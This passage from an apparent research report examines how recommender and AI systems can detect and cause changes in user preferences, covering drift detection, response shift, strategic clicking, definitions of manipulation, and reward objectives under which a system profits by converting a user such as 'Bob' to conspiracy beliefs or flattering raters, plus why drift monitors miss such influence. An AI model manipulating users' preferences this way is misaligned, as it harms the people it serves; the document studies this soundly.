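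Since the study had no retest after a few days, we can't divide the disagreement into noise and change. But the users' explanations show that some of it wasn't noise. One user had wanted a report to interpret AI hallucinations in a certain theoretical way, and later declined this because they were now "interested in solutions, not new insights". Another had asked for definitions of fall detection to suit their audience. Five months later, reading the report for themselves, they rejected the definitions because they "already know what a fall is". That user's taste in reports may well have stayed the same, but the log of selections didn't record who the report was for.

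### How long a change has to last

The season, the task at hand and the people someone is with can temporarily change what they choose. Recurrent drift is the return of an earlier pattern after some time, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*.

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define a pattern as stable if it stays the same for at least a time φ. They call a departure a "blip" if it lasts no longer than a time β, as when shoppers behave differently on Cyber Monday. They leave both values to the analyst because suitable ones differ between applications. The choice can affect how a change is classified. For example, if viewers watch fewer documentaries during a six-week school holiday, their holiday viewing counts as a new stable pattern if φ is one month, but not if φ is three months.

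Webb and colleagues also distinguish the magnitude of a change, which is the difference between its start and end, from its path length, which is the total movement in between. If the documentary rate falls from 40% to 25% in July and returns to 40% in September, the change from June to September has zero magnitude but a positive path length. An analyst who compared only June and September would miss the drop, and one who stopped in July might conclude that viewers had permanently lost interest.

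Even without holidays, waiting for more evidence avoids some mistakes but delays the response to real changes. CuSum, a standard detector, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, updates it after every session, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reviews the proof that, as false alarms become rare, no detector with CuSum's false-alarm rate has a substantially shorter worst-case delay.

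When the weekday documentary rate falls from 40% to 25%, each later session adds about 0.05 to the total on average. The mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h sessions, and the detection delay is roughly h/0.05 sessions. If the service accepts one false alarm per 1,000 sessions, it will detect the fall after about 140 sessions. If it accepts only one per 100,000, it will need about 230. 140 sessions take about four days across a service with 1,000 weekday sessions a month, but almost eleven months for a single viewer with three weekday sessions a week.

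CuSum would also raise an alarm during the school holiday, and rightly, because viewers did respond differently. More sessions wouldn't show whether the change will last, so the service has to wait to find out. Suppose 100 viewers change their choices, 20 permanently and 80 temporarily. The temporary changes last three weeks on average and are equally likely to end on any day.

| Time the service waits | Temporary changes still present | Lasting changes | Share of remaining changes that last |
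|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 41 | 20 | 33% |
| 6 weeks | 11 | 20 | 65% |
| 12 weeks | 1 or 2 | 20 | 93% |

After twelve weeks, the service would rarely mistake a temporary change for a lasting one, but until then it would have recommended the wrong films to the 20 viewers whose preferences had changed permanently.

The service may be able to ignore a predictable temporary change without waiting for it to pass. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) formalizes the problem of detecting a critical change while ignoring a nuisance change. The analyst must know how each change affects the data, but not when either occurs. Last summer's records might show the usual effect of a school holiday, but a loss of interest in documentaries would be very hard to detect during the holiday if it had the same effect on the data.

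Some changes are worth detecting even though they are temporary. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) notes that such a change can end before the detector reacts, so researchers maximise the chance of detecting it within a fixed window. A streaming service could then offer family films during the holidays without changing anyone's long-term profile. Some AI assistants with memory similarly try to separate temporary wishes from lasting ones.

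But duration alone is a poor test of whether a preference has changed. A new parent may watch short comedies for three years and go back to long documentaries once the child sleeps through the night. A better test is whether the change persists when the old circumstances return. If viewers are alone in the evenings again in September and still choose documentaries only 25% of the time, the holiday can't explain why the rate is still low.

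There is some evidence that old tastes persist. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, tried giving older film ratings less weight when predicting new ones. Predictions improved as the decay slowed and were best with no decay. Koren concluded that many old preferences persisted, although users did change their tastes. Old ratings also helped show which films appeal to the same people, so the result doesn't measure persistence alone. Koren's own models instead let each user's general rating level drift slowly, with a separate adjustment for each day. The daily adjustment can account for a bad mood, or for someone else in the household using the account for an evening.

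### Changed standards

Ratings can also change because people judge by a different standard. Researchers who study quality of life call this response shift. In 1979, Howard and colleagues evaluated a training programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they said the programme had helped. Howard attributed this to a change in their standards for judging dogmatism.

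*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines response shift as a change in people's answers that a change in the thing being measured doesn't fully explain. It discusses three causes, only some of which involve a change of preference.

Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard. For example, someone rates their back pain 5 out of 10, then suffers the extreme pain of renal colic. They now rate the same back pain 3, because 10 has come to mean something worse. Similarly, a viewer who has just seen a masterpiece may give three stars to films that used to get four. If she still ranks those films in the same order, her preferences haven't changed.

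Reprioritisation is a change in how much the parts of something matter to a person. After a car crash that causes permanent motor damage, good relationships may become more important to someone's quality of life than physical abilities. If this lasts, it is a change of preference, because the person would now give up more physical ability to have good relationships. But in some of the 14 studies reviewed in *Response shifting*, severe effects of treatment had forced patients to change their goals. A patient who stops running because she no longer can may still want to run.

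Reconceptualisation is a change in what a person thinks a question is about. For instance, after a depressive disorder, someone may count exhaustion as part of their mental health when they used to think of it as physical. This changes what their answer means but doesn't necessarily change their preferences. Reconceptualisation is hard to isolate because it commonly occurred with reprioritisation in the studies that *Response shifting* reviewed.

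Howard and colleagues' remedy was the then-test. After the second questionnaire, people also use their present standards to rate how they were at the time of the first. Suppose a patient rates her fatigue 5 out of 10 both before and after chemotherapy but, looking back, rates her earlier fatigue 3. Her first two ratings are the same, but by her present standard her fatigue has risen by two points. The difference between her original 5 and her retrospective 3 is the estimated recalibration.

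The then-test relies on memory. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) warn in *Critical examination of current response shift methods* that people may reconstruct the past from their present state and a belief about how they ought to have changed. Someone who has taken a course and assumes it worked may remember being worse off than they were. They may also want to justify the effort or please the researcher. Any of these biases can look like recalibration. The then-test also can't detect the other two causes of response shift, reprioritization and reconceptualization.

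Measurement-invariance models avoid the problem of memory by asking several questions on both occasions. They treat each answer as

answer = τ + λ × (quality of life) + error

Here τ sets the general level of the answers to that question, and λ is how strongly they depend on the person's quality of life, which the model infers from all the questions together. An analyst tests whether τ and λ stay the same over time. In the version that *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) attributes to Oort, a change in τ indicates recalibration and a change in λ indicates reprioritisation. If λ is zero on one occasion but not the other, people have started or stopped treating the question as relevant, which indicates reconceptualisation.

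This works only if most questions are unaffected, because they provide the benchmark for the rest. If people became equally lenient on every question, the analyst would conclude that their quality of life had improved. The models also assume that most people shift in the same direction, so the test may find nothing if half become stricter and half more lenient. A detected shift can also have more than one cause. Sébille and colleagues describe patients whose ratings of their most acute pain fall while their general pain hardly changes. These patients may have adapted to the pain or taken painkillers that reduce only acute pain. Only adaptation would be a response shift, but either could produce the same ratings.

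Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies that looked for response shift, mostly by these two kinds of method or variants of them. Of these studies, 130 found some response shift, but only 793 (16%) of the 4,868 effects tested showed it. The sizes of the shifts varied widely. When they grouped the results by features such as method and patient population, the median recalibration in most groups was between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and the median for the other two kinds of shift rarely exceeded 0.15. These figures come from health research, where many patients had been through something serious, so they may not apply to people rating films.

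### The Netflix ratings of early 2004

In early 2004, the average film rating on Netflix jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Koren studied this jump in more than 100 million ratings by about half a million customers between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. He considered three explanations. Netflix may have become better at matching people with films. Customers may have begun to rate films more generously overall. Or newer customers may have had less refined tastes than the early adopters.

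Koren found a strong rise in ratings even among customers who had been rating films before 2003, so newcomers alone can't explain it. A change in the mix of people had been a plausible explanation because the vast majority of customers in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later.

To examine the other two explanations, Koren used a model that splits each rating into a baseline and a match:

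rating = (overall average + film effect + user effect) + match

Suppose the overall average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe gives 0.3 stars less than the average user. The baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is then 3.9. The match raises or lowers this depending on how well the film suits Joe's tastes. If users start rating more generously, the change should appear in the baseline, while an improvement in recommendations should appear in the match.

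The match increased steadily from early 2004 onwards, while the baseline made a single, smaller jump at about the time the ratings rose. Koren took the steady increase as evidence of better matching, which is credible because Netflix's recommendations drove 60% of its rentals. For the jump, Koren suggested that Netflix might have changed the labels on its stars. If five stars had once meant "superb movie" and now meant "loved it", more films would earn five stars. Koren gave no evidence that the labels had changed.

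New labels would cause customers to recalibrate their ratings, but we can't tell from the baseline whether this happened, because it would also have risen if customers had started to enjoy every film a little more. This ambiguity matters less for detecting a change of preference between films, because a customer's ranking of the films stays the same if all their ratings rise by the same amount.

The match is harder to interpret. It rises when Netflix recommends films that suit people's existing tastes, but it could also rise because customers came to like what Netflix recommended, since the model lets tastes change. Repeated ratings of the same films would help distinguish the two, because a change of taste should raise a customer's ratings of some films relative to others, but Koren's analysis kept only the latest rating when a customer had rated a film more than once.

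### Clicking to steer recommendations

People also change their responses to influence what a system shows them later. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 people in the United States in May 2025. Sixty-eight had deliberately interacted with something to see more of it, and 62 had avoided interacting with something to see less of it. Thirty-two had done one or the other to influence what other people saw, for instance to help a small creator. The researchers asked whether people had ever done these things, so the figures don't measure what share of clicks is strategic.

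In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question of people who had just taken part in an experiment. About 47% described steering the recommendations on platforms they used, 28% didn't, and the other answers were unclear. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is a rough average with a standard deviation of 19 points. One participant sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Another gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, to hear more punk.

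The experiment itself gives firmer evidence. Its 750 participants used a music player built by the researchers, who told a random subset that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and told the rest that it learned mainly from listening time. The player worked the same way for everyone. People who were told that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time mattered. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, a difference in musical taste can't explain the gap. A streaming service that added a line to its app about how it uses likes could therefore see likes rise sharply with no change in what anyone enjoys.

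Watching time can also reflect users' attempts to steer their recommendations. In the interviews reported in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people deliberately adjusted how long they lingered on a post. One had followed 6,000 accounts, largely to get more recommendations for the same kind of content. A TikTok experiment described in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) suggests that this kind of steering can work. Videos on a chosen topic made up 30.5% of the feed of an account that kept watching them, but only 16% for an account that signalled disinterest only through its behaviour.

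Cen and colleagues model a strategic user as someone who maximises their enjoyment over all future recommendations, not just the current one. Suppose a viewer would get one unit of enjoyment from tonight's documentary, but expects watching it to bring her three more documentaries, each in place of a film she would enjoy half a unit more. She skips it, because she would gain 1 unit tonight and lose 1.5 later. If she then learns that the service ignores what she watches, she will start watching documentaries again, and her existing interest in them will look new in the log.

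For the same reason, Cen and colleagues warn that clicks under two algorithms may not be comparable. Users may click "like" more often under a new algorithm because they dislike its suggestions and want to push it towards something else.

Strategic responses still reveal a preference, so discarding them would be a mistake. The viewer who skips the documentary wants fewer documentaries in her mix, even though she would enjoy this one. A service could test for strategy by offering randomly chosen viewers a few sessions that don't affect their recommendations, and comparing these with similar viewers' ordinary sessions. If people choose documentaries more often in the test sessions, they have probably been avoiding them to shape their recommendations. The test only works if viewers believe the service's promise to ignore what they watch during it.

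## What makes a change of preference genuine rather than manipulated

Suppose a streaming service has established that the same viewers, choosing from the same films in the same circumstances, now want different things. The service still has to decide whether to follow the new preferences, and that may depend on whether the change came about in an acceptable way.

Whether a person's preferences have changed is a separate question from whether she was manipulated. An advert disguised as a film poster can trick a viewer into clicking without changing her preferences, and years of propaganda can leave someone with new preferences as real and lasting as any others. A change is real if the person's lasting disposition has changed, and genuine if it also came about acceptably. Accounts differ on what "acceptably" means, as four cases show.

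- A music service plays a listener jazz for months, and she comes to love it.
- A viewer reads a sound argument that the makers of a wildlife series harmed animals, and comes to prefer other documentaries.
- Autoplay gets a man into the habit of watching short videos until two in the morning. At midnight he wants the next video more than sleep, and every morning he regrets it.
- Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but a system keeps showing them to him until he believes them. He is now glad that it did.

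*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Bob to test rules for AI systems that can change what people want.

### Change for reasons

One account looks at the reasons behind a preference. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?!*, model people as focusing on only some properties of their options. Suppose a customer is choosing between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet. She ranks a healthy cake above a sweet one whenever she considers both properties. If she thinks only about sweetness, she prefers the sweet cake, and if she starts to think about health as well, her preference reverses. In symbols, she weakly prefers x to y when

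{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

Here M is the set of properties she focuses on, and ≥ is her ranking of combinations of properties. The ranking stays the same, and only M changes.

Like Stigler and Becker, Dietrich and List explain changing choices by something stable underneath. But the customer in their example always knew which cake was healthy, so she has learned nothing new. They argue that new information can't explain every change. The standard theory of learning assumes that a person has already given some probability to each relevant outcome, which leaves out possibilities they had never thought of. The theory also doesn't easily explain a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. The man with the late-night habit does something similar if he leaves his phone in the kitchen. In *A model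 of non-informational preference change*, Dietrich and List extend the approach to changes that come from experience. For example, the jazz listener may always have known that jazz is improvised, but only started to care about that after hearing a lot of it.

Dietrich and List distinguish the reasons that motivate a person from the reasons that should. The viewer who gave up the wildlife series now cares whether making a film harmed animals, which most people would accept as a good reason. Bob also has a reason, because he now cares whether a film exposes a cover-up. Their model describes both changes equally well. To reject Bob's change, we need a separate standard for which properties should matter, and Dietrich and List don't specify one.

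### Adaptation and endorsement

The political theorist Jon Elster was concerned with adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit what is available. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. According to Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Elster objected that such preferences are not autonomous. The fox never decides to want less, and doesn't know why it has stopped wanting the grapes. A Stoic who trains himself to want only what he can have may end up with the same desires, but he chose them. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen have a different objection. People who have long been poor may ask for little, so whether they get what they ask for is a bad measure of how well they are doing.

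If a streaming service removed documentaries from its home page and viewers then decided they had never much liked them, the service could have produced sour grapes. The jazz listener's case is less clear. She gained a taste instead of losing one, but if the service played little else, her taste also fits what was on offer. Elster's account doesn't help much with Bob, since nothing he wanted was out of reach.

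The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have preferences about which of their desires should govern what they do. A man who watches videos until two in the morning might want the next video but not want to act on that desire. By this standard the desire isn't fully his own, whereas a listener's love of jazz is hers if she is happy to have it.

Bob is the hardest case for this account. He endorses his new preference, but only because of the influence that produced it. We could ask whether he would still endorse it after learning how it came about. That would identify people who are horrified by what they learn, but Bob might say he was lucky that the system opened his eyes. We could instead ask what he would want if he were fully informed and free of bias. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that nobody is ever in that position, so nobody can report what they would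 want in it.

### Incentive, intent, concealment and harm

Accounts of manipulation also examine whoever exerts the influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews definitions of manipulation and identifies four features that those definitions draw on.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise the score it is trained to maximise. For example, a music service trained to maximise listening time would score higher if it gave listeners a taste for whatever keeps them listening longest. But a system may never act on such an incentive, and one that behaves at random could, though it is extremely unlikely, act manipulatively without having learned to.

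Intent is harder to establish. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. One definition they review requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Researchers often can't check what a system foresaw, because they can't easily read its model of the world. But a definition without intent would count some accidents as manipulation, such as a harmful recommendation that a system tried once at random. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests using the designers' intentions instead, or asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. Foreseeability suits the autoplay case, since designers can predict that some people will keep watching when they want to stop. The paper counts even a lost chance to do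 the laundry as harm, because such losses can add up to years of scrolling.

Concealment is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully agree to it, and coercion if people know but don't agree. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that guilt trips can manipulate openly. A son whose mother sighs that she will be alone at Christmas may know what she is doing and give in anyway. This isn't persuasion, because he hasn't meaningfully agreed to the pressure, or coercion in the usual sense, because he is free to refuse. It seems a good counterexample, although Franklin and colleagues accept that more concealment usually means more manipulation.

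On one definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires a view of what is good for them. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort. The default may do a lot of good and still bypass people's judgement. Some researchers leave harm out of the definition of manipulation and count all intentional influence, but then a tutoring program that sets exercises to improve a pupil's maths would be manipulative even if the pupil had asked for it.

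The accounts give different verdicts on the four cases.

| Account | Jazz | Sound argument | Late-night videos | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | Acceptable if the music itself won her over | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Not acceptable if his reasons are bad |
| Adaptation | Doubtful if she heard little else | Acceptable | No clear verdict | No clear verdict |
| Endorsement | Acceptable | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
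| Concealment | Depends on what she knew | Acceptable if open | Depends on what he knew | Not acceptable if he didn't know |
| Harm | Acceptable | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Depends on which Bob judges |

The accounts disagree about which changes are genuine, not just about how strict to be. Under the endorsement account, Bob's change is genuine and the late-night habit isn't, but the concealment account could reverse both judgments if the man understands how autoplay works. Even a change produced by the sound argument counts as genuine only if whoever made the argument was being straightforward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of stopping someone from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes, which creates a false overall impression even though every statement is true.

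### Can behaviour show that a change is genuine?

Most of these verdicts depend on facts that a log of clicks doesn't contain. This suggests a general argument:

1. Whether a change is genuine depends on how it came about or on whether the person endorses it.
2. Changes that differ in these ways can produce the same behaviour.
3. A detector sees only behaviour.

It follows from these premises that a detector can't determine whether a change of preference is genuine, so any objection has to be to one of the premises.

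The best objection to the first premise is that nobody chooses where their preferences come from. Parents, schools and friends shape everyone's tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people always form preferences by interacting with the world, so influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Perhaps only the preference's present features matter, such as whether it fits the person's other aims and would give way to good evidence. The listener's love of jazz would then be genuine however she acquired it. This is a strong objection to any account that requires preferences to be free of influence. But it doesn't help the detector much, because an ordinary log doesn't show whether a preference would give way to evidence either.

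*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that aligning an AI with people whose preferences change requires understanding the mechanism behind the change. People's moral decisions may drift over a series of questions because they have stopped weighing all the information in front of them, or because they have gradually worked out what they think. An AI system should arguably ignore the drift in the first case and follow it in the second.

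The second premise is true of any one log, but different causes often lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The popcorn experiments exposed a habit by making people eat with the other hand. Undoing a suspected cause can also help tell causes apart. If an argument changed a viewer's mind, refuting that argument may change it back. Once a researcher specifies which properties each circumstance brings to mind, Dietrich and List's model predicts what the person will prefer in each circumstance, so it can support such tests.

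Even so, these tests can't always detect manipulation. Suppose two viewers hear the same false rumour about a film director. One hears it from a friend who believes it, and the other from a service that invented it to promote a rival's film. The viewers may behave identically in every later situation and drop the belief after the same correction. No experiment on the viewers alone could show which one the service had deceived, because the difference lies in what the service did.

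This makes the third premise the easiest to reject, since a service has evidence beyond its users' behaviour. It can record what it showed people and what it trained its system to maximise, and those records might settle the case of the rumour. It can also ask users directly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking them in advance how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and, after their preferences change, whether they approve of the change.

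Service records and users' own reports are both incomplete evidence. The records show what the service did, but not what users would have wanted if it had acted differently. The service's designers may not understand the strategies a complex system has learned. Users may say a system changed them simply because they were asked, and the influence itself produced Bob's approval. The service may also lose money if it acts on the answers. The argument therefore holds against a monitor that only reads clicks, but it doesn't establish that nobody can tell a genuine change from a manipulated one.

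### When the reward function changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that even if a system knew what its users wanted at every moment and how each of its actions would change that, it would still face a choice that its data can't settle.

A Markov decision process is a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, aiming for the highest total reward. Normally a single reward function R(s, a, s′) scores every move from state s to state s′ by action a. In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the score R_θ(s, a, s′) also depends on θ, the user's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change. Here θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

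At each step, the system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. The two Bobs score these actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

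Before Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he wants the system never to show them to him, even if he later becomes a believer. Once he believes in them, he wants the system always to show them, even if he later stops believing. No course of action is best by both standards, a situation that Carroll, Foote and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

Over three steps, doing nothing earns 3 × 10 = 30. If the system always shows conspiracy theories and Bob scores each step as he feels at the time, it earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises this total will therefore convert him. Over two steps it would do nothing, because that earns 20 and converting him earns 0.

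### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives, one of which scores each step by Bob's feelings at the time. The table shows what the system chooses under each objective when Bob starts in his original state and the system has three steps.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Choice for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | Convert him |
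| Final reward | Bob at the end | Convert him |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designers choose | Depends on the designers |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how his reward function develops | Do nothing |
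| ParetoUD | Every Bob that could exist | Do nothing |

Real-time reward and final reward both let a system score well by changing the person's preferences. Final reward is worse here because it gives no weight to Bob's original objection, so a system optimizing it converts him even if there is only one step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also prove a more general result about real-time reward in simple cases with two reward functions and no way back to the original one. If the person's long-run average score after the change would be higher than any possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

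They argue that recommenders trained by trial and error to maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward, and chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closest to final reward. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, but they fit the known tendency of such chatbots to flatter people, since a flattered rater may give a higher score.

**Scores from a fixed or outside standard.** Scoring by initial reward protects Bob's original preferences, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it keeps him one. It can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his initial wishes encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though that life scores −10 per step by his new standards.

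Scoring by how Derek would have developed without the system doesn't help, because without it he would have gone on longing to be a poet. Letting designers choose which of his selves to go by works only if they choose well. If they chose the ambitious one, he would still end up miserable.

Limiting a system to short-term planning prevents long campaigns of persuasion, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait earns a click now and reduces the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead keeps serving it to anyone who still trusts the system. A real-time system that looks further ahead avoids clickbait until the last step, when losing trust can no longer affect later steps. Longer planning can therefore prevent some kinds of unwanted influence while making others possible.

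Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence on how the reward function develops, including influence that people would welcome. ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, is less strict. It allows an action plan only if every possible self scores it at least as high as doing nothing, and no other such plan is better for one self without being worse for another. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. If every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, the system may encourage either career.

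Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD, so ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. The first claim isn't quite right, because the efficiency condition rules out doing nothing in Taylor's case. The second is fair, since ParetoUD chooses the default action in four of the five examples that Carroll, Foote and colleagues tabulate, which don't include Taylor's.

In the fifth example, which they admit is implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. Under ParetoUD, the system makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so he drinks two. Every possible Charlie would rate this at least as highly as doing nothing, but many people would object to the method. So even ParetoUD, which looks like the most cautious rule, can allow questionable influence, because it takes into account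 only the results and not how the system achieved them.

No formula that uses only the scores would solve this problem. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes now but would want once she had more energy. Her scores are exactly the same as Bob's, with tired Diana in place of the original Bob and energetic Diana in place of the conspiracy theorist. Anyone who thinks the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone must be relying on something the model leaves out.

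### The earlier self or the later self

The earlier self isn't always the better judge, even though the system hasn't yet influenced it and Bob's case makes trusting it appealing. Earlier selves can be wrong about what they will enjoy, as Derek was, and the jazz listener knows far more about jazz now than she did before she heard it. Always siding with the earlier self would also stop people from outgrowing their old preferences.

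Adding the two selves' scores together doesn't avoid the choice, because it assumes that −100 from one Bob and 100 from the other are on the same scale. Original Bob could also argue that his score should be even lower than −100 if the system plans to show him conspiracy theories for years. The other Bob could then raise his own score, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that they could keep doing this forever.

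Kanwal and Tran give the later self a say but don't let it decide alone. They propose several limits on a system, including three that bear directly on Bob. The person should not, looking back from the end, strongly prefer that things had gone differently. The system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences. And it should not move those preferences too far or too fast compared with some baseline. They express the overall limit as

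Σ_t d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B

E_π[θ_t] is the person's expected preferences at time t under the system's policy π, E_π₀[θ_t] is the same expectation under the baseline policy π₀, d is the distance between them, and B is the maximum total change allowed.

Bob passes the test of looking back, since he is glad the system converted him. The limit on factual errors would protect him if someone can show that the theories are false. That limit also separates him from Diana, who can enjoy exercise without believing anything false. But it wouldn't help someone whom a system had talked into a new political ideal or a taste for luxury without any factual mistake. Only the limit on the amount of change, B, would apply then, and Kanwal and Tran don't say how large B should be. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when people's existing path is harmful, as in addiction.

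The formula can also miss influence because it compares averages. If a system is equally likely to push someone one step left or right politically, the person's expected position doesn't change, and the measured influence can be zero. Carroll, Foote and colleagues define influence by comparing the full range of possible outcomes, so their definition would count this as influence.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from single users to populations. A system that holds closely to one fixed set of values will fail to follow a society whose values shift between generations, much as a system that optimizes initial reward fails to follow a person who has changed their mind. The paper studies how the strength of alignment interacts with environmental change, social connections and differences among people.

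Consent is another fact missing from Bob's and Diana's scores. Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she knew she would resist the nudges, but Bob never asked anyone to change his mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, in which people score the system's actions but can't directly score a change in their own state of mind. If they could, a person's earlier self might decide which methods of influence are allowed, and their later self might judge the result. The jazz listener, for example, could agree to hear unfamiliar music without knowing whether she would like it.

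A person's own instructions can also conflict. In another example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant may not have influenced either instruction. It could have asked her at the start how she wanted to cancel the rule, for example by repeating the request a week later. She could then cancel it after a lasting change of mind, but probably not because of a passing craving.

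## How a system can change the preferences it tracks

A service's operators can judge whether its influence on users was acceptable only if they know it had some. In story (d), the streaming service promoted thrillers all spring, weekday viewers came to like them more, and the service then learned from those viewers' choices. This loop has six steps.

1. The service estimates from past sessions how much a viewer likes each kind of film.
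2. It ranks films by that estimate.
3. The ranking changes her exposure. She now sees eight thrillers and two documentaries, where she used to see five of each.
4. After some weeks of this, her tastes may change.
5. She chooses a film, and the log records her response.
6. The service updates its estimate from the log and returns to step 2.

Her preferences can change only in step 4, which the log doesn't record. The loop can also run without that step. Suppose she likes both genres equally and picks one of the ten films at random. Because eight of them are now thrillers, she picks a thriller 80% of the time instead of 50%. If the service doesn't account for which films it showed her, it will treat this as a growing taste for thrillers and show her even more of them.

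*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in the data caused by an algorithm's behaviour. If a crash-prediction program is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, the shift isn't auto-induced, because the program didn't cause the change in weather. If drivers brake because the program warned them, the shift is auto-induced, and it is also desirable. The term covers both covariate shift and concept shift. A news site that drives moderate readers away with inflammatory stories changes P(X), while one whose stories make its readers more interested in a topic changes P(Y|X). Only the second site has changed its readers' preferences, provided the new interest lasts.

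### Stable models and optimal models

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and responses that results from using that model. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it gives rise to:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

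Here Z is one record of an input and a response, and ℓ is the error on that record. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of the available models, each judged on its own D(θ). A stable model has the lowest error on the data it produced, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

A numerical example, adapted from the paper's example of a biased coin, shows the difference. Suppose viewers choose between one documentary and one thriller. Without the service's influence, documentary fans would choose the documentary 70% of the time and everyone else 30%. The service predicts that fans will choose it 50% + θ of the time and the others 50% − θ. A higher prediction makes the documentary more prominent, so the actual rates are 70% + θ/4 for fans and 30% − θ/4 for the others.

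A model that predicts 70% for fans raises their rate to 75%. Retraining then raises the prediction to 75%, which raises the rate to 76.25%, and so on until both settle at about 76.7%. The model is stable at that point, but the optimal model predicts a higher rate.

| Model | Prediction for fans | Fans' actual rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
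| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model's predictions are ten points too high for fans and ten points too low for everyone else, but it has the lowest error because it makes people easier to predict. Ordinary retraining would replace it with a model that predicts 80%, and later models would return to 76.7%. But a procedure that tries many models and keeps the one with the lowest error in use could find it, even if no one intended to make viewers more predictable.

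In this framework, D(θ) depends only on the current model, so the fans would return to 70% as soon as the influence stopped. The framework therefore describes changes in responses, which prominence alone may cause. Describing a lasting change of taste requires a model in which recommendations still have an effect after they end.

### Why drift monitors miss it

Once the stable model is in place, its predictions match the choices exactly, and the error and the data stay the same from month to month. A monitor that compares June with May finds neither covariate shift nor concept shift. But fans still choose documentaries 6.7 points more often than they would have without the service. The monitor misses this effect because the service had finished changing fans' preferences before May, and the log has no month without its influence to compare with.

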